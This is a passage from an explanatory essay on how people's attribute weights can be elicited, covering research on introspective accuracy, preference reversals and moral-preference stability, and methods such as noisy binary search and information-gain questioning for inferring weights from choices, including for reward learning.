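| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. Leaving these people out lowers the averages a little. The last row shows that people weren't just remembering which attributes they had ignored.

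These results surprised the experts. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. People in the studies were less accurate at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which of the three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

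However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate exchange rate. Suppose our flat-hunter's choices fit weights of 0.57 for rent, 0.29 for the commute and 0.14 for size, but they report 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24, which are halfway between those weights and equal ones. The correlation is 1, because the reported weights rise and fall in step with the fitted ones. But over the original ranges, the reported weights imply paying £5.47 to save a minute, instead of the true £4. Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which was 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, on a scale where the largest possible weight is 1. An error of 0.13 hardly matters for an attribute with a weight of 0.9, but it can more than double or halve the exchange rate for one with a weight of 0.2.

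### Could an onlooker have worked it out?

To test whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues recruited another 421 people as observers. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one person from the earlier studies, then reported that person's weights. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

The observers did fairly well with homes, where their average correlation was about 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the people who had made the choices. With films, it was only about 0.32, compared with 0.57. So, contrary to what Nisbett and Bellows found, the people who made the choices knew something that an attentive outsider with the same evidence did not.

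That knowledge may not have come from introspection. Someone may have known for years that they hate small homes, which an observer couldn't know. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such private knowledge and found none. Observers were no more accurate about people of similar age and background, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves. But the researchers didn't ask anyone for weights before the choices, a control that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Morris and colleagues accept that their results don't settle the question.

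The two sides also tested different influences. The stockings study tested the effect of position on a table, which hardly anyone thinks of as a feature of stockings, whereas Morris and colleagues printed the names of the nine attributes and asked about those. A person could know how much they cared about the size of a home without knowing that they tend to choose whichever home is on the right. The sceptical view therefore remains plausible for influences that nobody has listed. An annotator comparing two pieces of text usually has no list of attributes, and Morris and colleagues think people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute is less explicit.

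### The Knowledge of Weights studies

Cash and Oppenheimer, two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, came to a less favourable conclusion with a shorter test called Knowledge of Weights. People make 14 choices, each among three options with six or seven attributes. They then divide 100% among the attributes according to how much they think each one influenced their choices. The researchers use the choices to estimate how much the person values each level of each attribute, such as each length of commute. An attribute's fitted weight is the difference in value between its most and least valued levels, divided by the sum of these differences for all the attributes.

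In four studies of school choice, *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found average correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 between stated and fitted weights. Parents of high-school children did no better than a general sample. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), the average correlation was about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for songs.

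These figures look much worse than 0.80, but they measure something different. Morris and colleagues compared the weights of different attributes within each person. If nearly everyone cares more about rent than about the garden, a person gets credit for saying so. Cash and Oppenheimer compared different people's weights for the same attribute, so a person gets credit only if they both cared about the garden more than others did and reported a higher weight for it. This test is harder, and a person who always gives the typical answer would fail it.

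Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to the percentages that real participants had stated. Even these simulated people averaged a correlation of only 0.79 in the first school study, compared with 0.52 for the real participants. For homes, jobs, colleges and partners, the simulated averages were between 0.59 and 0.65, and the real ones between 0.48 and 0.51.

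The gap is clearer in how often a person's stated and fitted weights favoured different options. In those four areas, this happened in 14% to 17% of choices for real people, 6% to 7% for simulated people with perfect knowledge, and about 67% for simulated people who chose at random. Real people were therefore much closer to perfect knowledge than to none. Cash and Oppenheimer's conclusion in the school paper that participants "did not know" how much weight they had placed on the attributes is too strong for these results.

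Cash and Oppenheimer's most useful result for anyone building a decision aid comes from 239 people who chose homes on one day and came back a day or two later for 14 new choices. The percentages people stated in the first session correctly predicted 81.5% of their choices in the second, almost as many as the weights fitted to their first-session choices (83.6%). Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The predictions from stated percentages also relied on people's choices, because the researchers used those, rather than people's reports, to work out which levels of each attribute people preferred. Some of the choices were probably also easy to predict, since a home that is better on most attributes will win under many different weights. Still, people who have just made a dozen choices seem able to give weights that predict similar choices soon afterwards.

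The results were less encouraging in the song study, where people chose among three real songs based on descriptions of features such as tempo and danceability, and then listened to all three. Only 40% liked their chosen song best, when guessing would give about 33%. People may have known which weights they used on the descriptions, but those weights did not predict well which song they would enjoy most.

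### Before the choices, or over other ranges

All these people reported their weights just after making a series of choices, so they had seen the ranges and could remember which differences had swayed them. Someone who fills in a form before looking at any flats has neither advantage. They may answer from a general sense of how important rent is, and von Nitzsch and Weber use this to explain why stated weights change too little when the range changes. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether people could have given equally accurate weights beforehand. The argument about introspection lacks this control, and it is also the test that questionnaire designers most need.

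Accurate reports can also mislead if someone applies them to options with other ranges, as happened when the letting agent added more expensive flats. A designer could record the original ranges, convert the weights to an exchange rate, and calculate new weights for the wider range. This works for people who used a weighted sum, and even for those who counted a few attributes equally. It doesn't work for someone who noticed only which flat was cheaper, because they treated a saving of £10 the same as one of £300. It also doesn't work for someone who looked only at the rent, because their choices imply that they would pay nothing for a shorter commute. They may have ignored the commute just to get through 100 choices quickly, and might not do so when signing a lease.

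People have more insight into their weights than the sceptics suggested, but the weights are still hard to collect. A committee deciding where to build a wind farm has not made 100 similar decisions that it can look back on. If a person has already made 100 choices, an analyst can estimate the weights from those without asking. People's reports of their weights are likely to be most useful after a short series of practice choices over the same ranges as the real decision.

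Even then, people's choices may change sooner than their reports do. When Cash and Oppenheimer's participants returned for their second session, they said their weights had hardly changed, and the percentages they stated in the two sessions had an average correlation of 0.76. But the weights fitted to their choices in the two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.47. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that this correlation would have been about 0.75 if people had kept strictly to the preferences they showed in the first session.

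## Do people have stable weights to report?

Cash and Oppenheimer's participants thought their weights had hardly changed between two sessions, but their choices had shifted. Perhaps they had no settled weights, and worked out what they wanted each time from the options on the screen. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, meaning one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question makes salient, rather than retrieving it from memory.

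Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, uses a joke about three baseball umpires to introduce the idea that people form preferences when asked for them. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If people are like the first umpire, each has a weight and reports it with some error, so a better questionnaire would get closer to it. If they are like the third, there is no existing weight for a questionnaire to measure. Slovic thinks the third umpire fits the evidence best, at least for complex or unfamiliar decisions. Most of that evidence comes from experiments in which people's preferences depended on how the experimenter asked for them.

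### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

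Anyone who prefers the safer of two bets should also ask more for it. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but they asked more for the riskier one 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the riskier bet every time they had earlier chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the prize and reducing it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. Sun and colleagues found that people also adjust too little in trade-off questions. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this explanation. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, but 34% of the time when the riskier bet had the smaller one. The losses didn't affect the prices people named. The relative size of the prizes affected those prices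 but not the choices. So weights fitted to the choices would have shown that losses mattered and prizes didn't, while weights fitted to the same people's prices would have shown the opposite.

In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the last one. Eleven still made reversals, and the experimenter then tried to talk them out of these. Suppose a student would rather play the safer bet, but prices it at $4 and the riskier bet at $6. The experimenter can sell the student the riskier bet for $6, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4. The student has lost $2, owns no bet, and should be willing to start again. Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing this argument. The other two insisted that their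 answers reflected how they felt.

The economists Grether and Plott suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake. For *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed 13 possible flaws and designed experiments to remove them. The reversals persisted, and were if anything more common when people's answers affected how much money they received. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

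### Whether mistakes could explain it

Some reversals must be careless mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic used the proportion of each combination of answers in their first experiment to test whether all the reversals could be.

| | Asked more for the safer bet | Asked more for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | a = 0.085 | b = 0.425 |
| Chose the riskier bet | c = 0.031 | d = 0.459 |

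Suppose that a proportion p of the students' true preferences are for the safer bet. Suppose too that they sometimes report the opposite of their true preference, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Some algebra removes both error rates and leaves

p × (1 − p) = (ad − bc) ÷ (a + d − b − c)

The right-hand side is about 0.29. But p × (1 − p) can't be more than 0.25, its value when p is one half. So no split of true preferences and pair of error rates can produce this table. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. However, the test assumes the same error rates for every student and every pair of bets, so a more flexible model of mistakes might fit the data better.

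Another possibility is that people's preferences run in a circle, as in Morton's example of the hot drinks. Slovic reviews a 1990 experiment that checked for this and found circular preferences in only about 10% of reversals. In the rest, people's prices disagreed with their choices between a bet and a sum of cash, mostly because they had overpriced the riskier bet.

Slovic and his colleagues explain the overpricing by what they call compatibility, meaning that an attribute counts for more when the answer is in the same units. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the prize counts for more when people set a price. When the experimenters replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also happen without gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier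 payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

### The main attribute counts for more in a choice

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, found a discrepancy that bears more directly on trade-off weights. They described two road safety programmes: X, with 500 casualties a year at a cost of $55 million, and Y, with 570 at a cost of $12 million. X costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, so anyone who chooses it is willing to pay at least $614,000 to prevent one casualty. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked X.

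Other people saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing, and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who says that X should cost $40 million, for example, values preventing the 70 extra casualties at $28 million, or $400,000 each, and so should choose Y when X costs $55 million. Choosing X at that price implies a value of at least $614,000 per casualty prevented. Two-thirds of the people who made a choice chose X, but only 4% of the people who filled in a number gave an answer that implied they would.

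Tversky and colleagues' explanation is that people who have to choose look for a reason, and being better on the most important attribute is a good one. Choosing this way is also easier than working out a trade-off. People who have to fill in a number, however, must think about amounts. Tversky and colleagues call this contingent weighting, because the weight depends on the kind of answer the person has to give. In an earlier study, Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options until both were equally attractive, and later asked them to choose between the two. People tended to choose whichever was better on the more important attribute, although their choices should have split about evenly if the options were equal.

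In the trade-off method for finding weights, people fill in a missing value of this kind. If rent matters most to the flat-hunter, the method may give rent less weight than their choices between flats do. Ratings would probably produce a third set of weights. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that ratings favoured the most important attribute less than choices did, but more than filled-in values did. Lee and Hare (2021), in *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, compared people's ratings of single snack foods with their choices between two. Across six datasets, models that kept the weights the same in both tasks explained the choices less well than models that let them differ.

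### Decoys and arbitrary prices

Other options on the list can also affect a preference. Suppose the flat-hunter is torn between a £900 flat 50 minutes from work and a £1,050 flat 20 minutes away, and the agent adds a third flat at £1,080, 25 minutes away. Nobody should take the third flat, since the second is cheaper and closer. But the third may act as a decoy by making the second look better.

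In 1992, Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% chose the pen. When the researchers added a second, less attractive pen, the share choosing the first pen rose to 46%. Fixed weights can't explain this increase, even if people make random mistakes, because adding an option should lower the first pen's share or leave it unchanged.

Later attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that decoys worked when every attribute was a number, but usually not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. That same year, Yang and Lynn got a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Decoys are therefore a weak tool for marketing, but questionnaires about weights usually present options as rows of numbers, the format in which Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that decoys worked.

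The best-known experiment on arbitrary prices has held up less well. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various goods at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet students in both groups offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. They seemed to know which goods they valued more, but not how much each was worth in dollars.

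When Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the same procedure in 2012, they found only very weak effects for everyday goods and none for gambles. Other researchers have reproduced the original effect, so it's probably real in some settings, but it would be unwise to assume that a random number can usually triple a price. The difference between choosing and pricing is stronger evidence for constructed preferences, since economists hostile to the idea reproduced it.

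### Practice and noise

In 1996 Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people do have consistent preferences but find out what they are only through practice, feedback and real consequences. On this view, people first respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, so a laboratory experiment with one round of odd questions would record their answers before they had discovered their preferences.

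In the same year, Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon* reported some support for this. People priced bets in a second-price auction, where the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, so bidders do best by bidding exactly what the bet is worth to them. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. Slovic acknowledges that such markets can eliminate reversals, but notes that they involve repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

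It is also unclear what people learn in these auctions. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported in 2003 that bids tended to move towards the previous round's market price. A trader who copies the market becomes more consistent without learning anything about their own preferences. Most people who supply weights also get no such training. For example, members of the public who give a weight to public acceptance of a wind farm don't later find out that their weight was wrong.

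Another reply is that each person has fixed weights but a random disturbance affects every answer, as random utility models assume. One such model, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts that people will often switch between options with similar rewards, so a changed answer about such options is not a sign that the person's weights have changed.

| | If the same question comes up again | If the question changes but the options don't | After practice with feedback |
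|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with noise | Answers vary in both directions, mostly on close calls | No systematic change | Perhaps less noise |
| Discovered preferences | Early answers vary and later ones settle | Differences shrink with experience | Every method leads to the same weights, which also hold in new settings |
| Constructed preferences | Answers agree if the same things are salient | Answers shift in a predictable direction | Answers settle, but on weights that depend on the training |

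The experiments on choosing and pricing are strong evidence against noise as the only explanation, since the shifts are large and mostly in one direction. Collins and James (2015) argue that noise and the form of the question together explain the reversals. This is plausible, but it means giving each person one set of weights for choosing and another for pricing, and someone would have to decide which set a decision aid should use.

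The best test of Plott's view would be to train people in one setting and see whether their weights stay the same in another. Amir and Levav (2008) reported that preferences learned in one context were unstable when the context changed. This result is closer to Slovic's view than to Plott's.

### The same kidney patients, again and again

These experiments all changed something about the question, whereas Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked the same question repeatedly. Their participants saw descriptions of two imaginary patients who needed a kidney and decided which of them should get the only one available. Each description listed eight attributes, including the years of life the patient would gain, years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

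Each session had 60 of these comparisons and took about 22 minutes, with about two days between sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and attributes in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. The results come from the 404, who were probably more conscientious than the people who dropped out or failed the attention checks.

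Keswani and colleagues measured a flip rate, which is how often a person's answer to a case differed from the one that person gave most often. It averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the case. It was lowest for two cases in which one patient was better on seven attributes and the other on one, and higher when the patients had two advantages each or four each. Twenty per cent is high on this measure. Someone who tossed a coin every time would have a flip rate of only 34% to 38%, because whichever patient came up more often would count as their usual answer.

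People also flipped more when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, when they considered more attributes, and when they spent longer deciding. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the flips are not just random noise. But a random utility model also predicts the most flips when the scores are close, so this finding doesn't rule out fixed weights.

The evidence that people's weights drift is stronger. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then calculated how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient, allowing for agreement by chance. Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so the models would disagree somewhat even if the person's weights didn't change. But that kind of error shouldn't grow with the time between sessions, and the disagreement did. The correlation between agreement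 and time was weak (−0.12), but the sessions covered little more than a week.

Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median of each measure. The 147 people with both stable answers and stable models used few attributes and relied increasingly on their favourite one, as did 49 people with stable answers but less stable models. Another 55 had unstable answers but stable models, and kept using many attributes. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures, and the importance they gave to each attribute kept changing. The reported correlation of 0.74 between session number and the amount of change in this last group is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure adds up the changes from one session to the next and so can only rise.

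The 132 people who finished all five sessions also described how they had decided. Those with the most stable answers showed the largest gap between the importance they said they gave each attribute and the importance fitted to their choices. They had used only a few attributes but reported that several others mattered. The differences between groups were only just significant, and disappeared when people ranked the attributes instead of scoring them. Still, people who decide consistently do not necessarily report their weights well.

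Finally, the researchers trained models to predict each person's choices. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher, on average, for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors for every group. Some of the difference is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer in 20% of cases like these, a model that always predicts their usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. Models trained on one session also made more errors as time went on, which is better evidence that preferences changed. For the most unstable group, this happened with three of the four sessions used for training.

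### Second thoughts or noise

Some of the same researchers had earlier run a smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). They asked people to judge kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed answers from 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 answered every repeated case the same way each time.

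Few of these changes were misclicks. After each choice, a confirmation window showed which patient would get the kidney, and people went back less than 2% of the time. Rushing doesn't explain the changes either, because on the controversial cases people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one.

Boerstler and colleagues also compared the fitted models with one another. Two models of the same person, each fitted to a different session, agreed on about 80% of possible cases. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73%. The gap probably understates how much more people resembled themselves than each other, because the models fitted to a single session were less accurate. Even an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule without mistakes would have reached only 89% in the first comparison.

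How a model should treat a changed answer depends on why the answer changed. Suppose someone sees the same case ten times, and picks patient A the first five times and patient B the last five. Another person alternates between A and B. Both have a flip rate of 50%. The order of the answers suggests that the first person changed their mind and the second never decided. But we can't tell from the choices alone whether the first person thought harder about the case or got tired of reading about eight attributes.

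Keswani and colleagues face this problem with the participants who relied more and more on a single attribute. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers. Or they may have been saving effort, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence of what they would want for a real patient. Both explanations predict the same choices. The participants who kept using many attributes are just as hard to interpret, since they may not have formed a view yet or may think each case deserves separate consideration.

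Some people may also have been indifferent. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can choose A on Monday and B on Thursday without any change in their weights. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an analyst can't just leave out the close cases, because those cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Almost any weights would produce the same choice in a case with an obvious answer.

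Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Those reasons may be wrong, since people report their weights imperfectly, but they could at least distinguish "I was tired" from "I decided that past crimes shouldn't count". A researcher could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Lichtenstein and Slovic did something like this with their eleven students, and nine of them changed an answer. But the interviewer had told the students their answers were inconsistent and pressed them to change, so the students may have constructed their new answers too.

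## Can the weights be inferred from choices instead?

An analyst who distrusts the weights people state can ask them to make choices instead, then work out which weights would explain those choices. Morris, Keswani and their colleagues did this to check people's reports and to track how their preferences changed. Many learning systems infer weights only from choices.

### Halving the price of a minute

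Suppose an analyst knows only that our flat-hunter would pay between £0 and £16 to shorten the commute by a minute. The analyst describes two flats of the same size. One costs £1,200 and is 10 minutes from work, and the other costs £800 and is 60 minutes away. The nearer flat saves 50 minutes for £400, or £8 a minute. If the flat-hunter picks the cheaper one, a minute must be worth less than £8 to them, which rules out half the possible rates. Each later question tests the middle of the remaining interval, so every answer halves it, and seven correct answers leave an interval 12.5 pence wide.

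The same idea works with more attributes. With three, each set of weights that add up to 1 is a point in a triangle, and each answer rules out every point on one side of a straight line across it.

But people make mistakes. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The method also can't recover from a mistake. If the flat-hunter carelessly picks the nearer flat in the first question, the analyst concludes that a minute is worth more than £8 and never tests a lower price. Even if the other six answers are careful, the estimate ends up just above £8, when the true rate is £4. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the answers, because none of them contradict each other.

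In practice, the risk varies between questions. People answer close calls less reliably, as the repeated kidney cases showed, and halving quickly leads to them. In the first section's example of the Bradley–Terry model, our flat-hunter chose a flat that was £30 better about 73% of the time. The table applies the same assumption to the seven questions, each about saving 50 minutes. At £4 a minute the flat-hunter is indifferent, and the table assumes they pick the nearer flat.

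| Question | Price tested, per minute | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8 | 99.9% |
| 2 | £4 | No correct answer |
| 3 | £6 | 97% |
| 4 | £5 | 84% |
| 5 | £4.50 | 70% |
| 6 | £4.25 | 60% |
| 7 | £4.125 | 55% |

The chance of getting through without a mistake is now only 19%.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Suppose the flat-hunter pays for the nearer flat at £2 a minute and at £5, but refuses at £4.50 and at £6. No rate fits all four answers, because anyone who would pay £5 should also pay £4.50. The analyst can still calculate how probable the answers would be under each rate. If the true rate is r and the price tested is p, then

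probability of choosing the nearer flat = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−50 × (r − p) ÷ 30))

where 50 is the number of minutes saved and 30 is the advantage in pounds that equals a reward lead of 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the four answers gives the likelihood of r. It is about 1 in 10,000 for a rate of £8, and reaches its highest value, 14%, at about £4.65, which becomes the estimate. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, do the same for several weights at once, looking for the weights that make a user's comparisons of robot behaviour most probable.

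Alternatively, the analyst can keep a probability for every rate and update it after each answer. With the same 10% error rate, and all rates from £0 to £16 equally likely at the start, the careless first answer reduces the probability of a rate below £8 to 10% instead of zero. The analyst next tests the price that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, which is now about £11.56. Each correct answer multiplies the probability of a rate below £8 by 1.8, so three correct answers raise it to 18%, then 32%, then 58%, which is enough to outweigh the wrong one.

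*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein, who studied how to send a number over an unreliable channel, and cites a proof that the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. To find the right one among n intervals, a method in *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) needs about

log₂(n) ÷ I(p)

questions, plus some smaller terms. Here p is the error rate and I(p) is the information in one answer, measured in bits. A perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit, and an answer with a 10% error rate carries 0.53. Finding the right interval of 12.5 pence among 128 therefore takes about 13 questions instead of seven, and a few more for confidence. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can do much better.

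These results assume the same chance of error on every question. If errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the estimate improves much more slowly once it is near the true rate. Even with well-chosen questions, our flat-hunter would have to answer about 90 to bring the estimate's typical error down to 12.5 pence, and four times as many to halve it.

### Questions that people can answer

The analyst would like to ask questions with unpredictable answers, since those should teach the most. But an answer can be unpredictable either because the analyst doesn't know the person's weights or because the person can't tell the options apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot whose user prefers some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. A question that halves that range would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which the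 user can't tell apart.

They also found a flaw in volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions. The rule picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate weights. Its formula gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical options, even though the answer would be random and reveal nothing about the weights. The rule had worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find this top-scoring question.

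Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the greatest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The second term measures how unsure the person would be. Two identical options score zero, because knowing the weights wouldn't help anyone predict the answer.

An analyst can test the price of £8 a minute with two flats that differ by one minute and £8, or with two that differ by 50 minutes and £400. Both questions split the interval at the same point, but under the Bradley–Terry formula, our flat-hunter answers the first correctly 53% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time. If all rates from £0 to £16 are equally likely, the first question provides about 0.004 bits on average and the second about 0.82. The analyst still has to test prices close to the person's own rate, but larger differences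 between the options make the answers more reliable. Larger differences also make it less safe to assume that every minute and every pound counts the same.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with 15 people who judged a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 who judged a real robot arm. In each task, people answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. However, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only be as good as its model of when people find a choice difficult.

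### How many questions the guarantees require

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use the geometric method to set the weights of a reward function. They keep the region of weights that is consistent with every answer so far and calculate a point near its centre. They then make up two behaviours whose comparison cuts the region through that point. The number of questions grows as n log κ, where n is the number of terms in the reward function and

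κ = nR ÷ ε

Here R is the radius of the box that contains all the weights considered at the start, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. Because of the logarithm, greater accuracy requires relatively few extra questions. With six terms and R equal to 1, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number of questions by only about half. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give the actual number of questions.

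This guarantee requires a linear reward and correct answers. Each question cuts through the middle of the region, so some weights remain possible whichever answer the person gives, and the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a careless answer, like the flat-hunter's first, causes no conflict.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) write in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that the version Shi and Knox recommend for most cases has no limit on the number of questions needed to bring the weights within a chosen error. The region of weights that fit the answers can keep losing volume but stay long and thin, so it can still contain very different weights. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore ask up to 30 questions of this kind and then switch to a method with a proven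 limit. They also prove that the number of questions any method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives.

They tested their method on 26 people from academic communities. Each question described two possible sets of results for the American system that allocates donor hearts, using six objectives such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. People answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40. The results leave out those who gave up, typically after about eight questions. Everyone who finished then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, and their fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% when answers of "too close to call" were excluded.

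The method was supposed to find each person's weights to within 0.05. If people had answered without error and had linear preferences, the fitted weights could have given the wrong answer only for pairs whose scores differed by less than about 0.07. But even when the researchers ignored disagreements on pairs whose scores differed by up to 0.1, 9% of the answers still didn't match the fitted weights. So at least one of the two assumptions was false.

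*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method in which people compare policies, which may have uncertain results. For example, a person might compare driving to the airport, which takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, with taking the subway, which always takes an hour. For k objectives, the number of questions needed grows as k log(k/ε).

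The method first finds a benchmark policy that the person values fairly highly. It then asks them to compare other policies with a lottery that gives them the benchmark with some probability and nothing otherwise. If someone finds a policy as good as a 60% chance of the benchmark, it must be worth 60% as much to them. The method searches for this probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and stops when the person can't say whether they prefer the policy or the lottery. Repeating this for enough different policies gives a set of equations that determines the weights.

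The guarantee holds only if the designer knows what each policy leads to and the person has linear, nonnegative weights. There must also be a "do nothing" option that scores zero on every objective, and the person must say "indistinguishable" exactly when two policies differ in value by ε or less. This ε, unlike the one in Shi and Knox's formula, is a property of the person, so asking more questions won't reduce it. The guaranteed limit on the loss from choosing an imperfect policy shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so halving it would require the person to notice differences an eighth of the size. The lotteries are also a weakness, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people's answers about bets depend on the form of the question.

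All these guarantees apply when the designer chooses the questions. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) instead used comparisons that 80 people had already made between language models' answers, taking up to eight from each person to narrow down their weights. The weights that remained possible settled only 110 (2.3%) of 4,847 further comparisons that couldn't be settled without weights because neither answer was at least as good on every criterion. A few ready-made comparisons evidently leave a wide range of weights possible.

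### When the scores on each objective are unknown

So far, the analyst has known the attributes and each option's value on them. Annotators who compare two texts usually have no such list, and without one, even unlimited choices can't determine the weights. Doubling a hidden attribute's weight and halving its values leaves every score unchanged, so the choices would be the same under either version.

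*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* asks whether it helps to let people also say that two options are equally good, or that they can't compare them because each is better in a different way. The designer has named the objectives, such as speed and safety, but doesn't know how a person scores the options on each one. The paper proves that enough varied comparisons reveal the total of these scores, which determines which option a person prefers. With two objectives, the comparisons also reveal the separate scores, except for which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores explain the answers equally well.

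This happens because, in the paper's model, the answers depend only on the sum and standard deviation of the differences between two options. Suppose one option is ahead by 3 on the first of three objectives and level on the others, so the differences are 3, 0 and 0. Differences of 2, 2 and −1 have the same sum and standard deviation, so they lead to the same answers. The data therefore can't show whether the option is better on one objective, or better on two and worse on the third. Changing a single comparison like this might conflict with the others, but the proof shows how to change all of them together so that they remain consistent.

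A designer who wants only the option with the highest total loses nothing, but one who wants to know how much the annotators cared about honesty, or to give honesty more weight later, needs more information than the comparisons provide. With two objectives, a policy that is best under some weighting of the learned objectives is also best under some weighting of the true ones. The guarantee is weaker for three objectives and, according to the paper, vacuous for more.

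### Demonstrations and instructions

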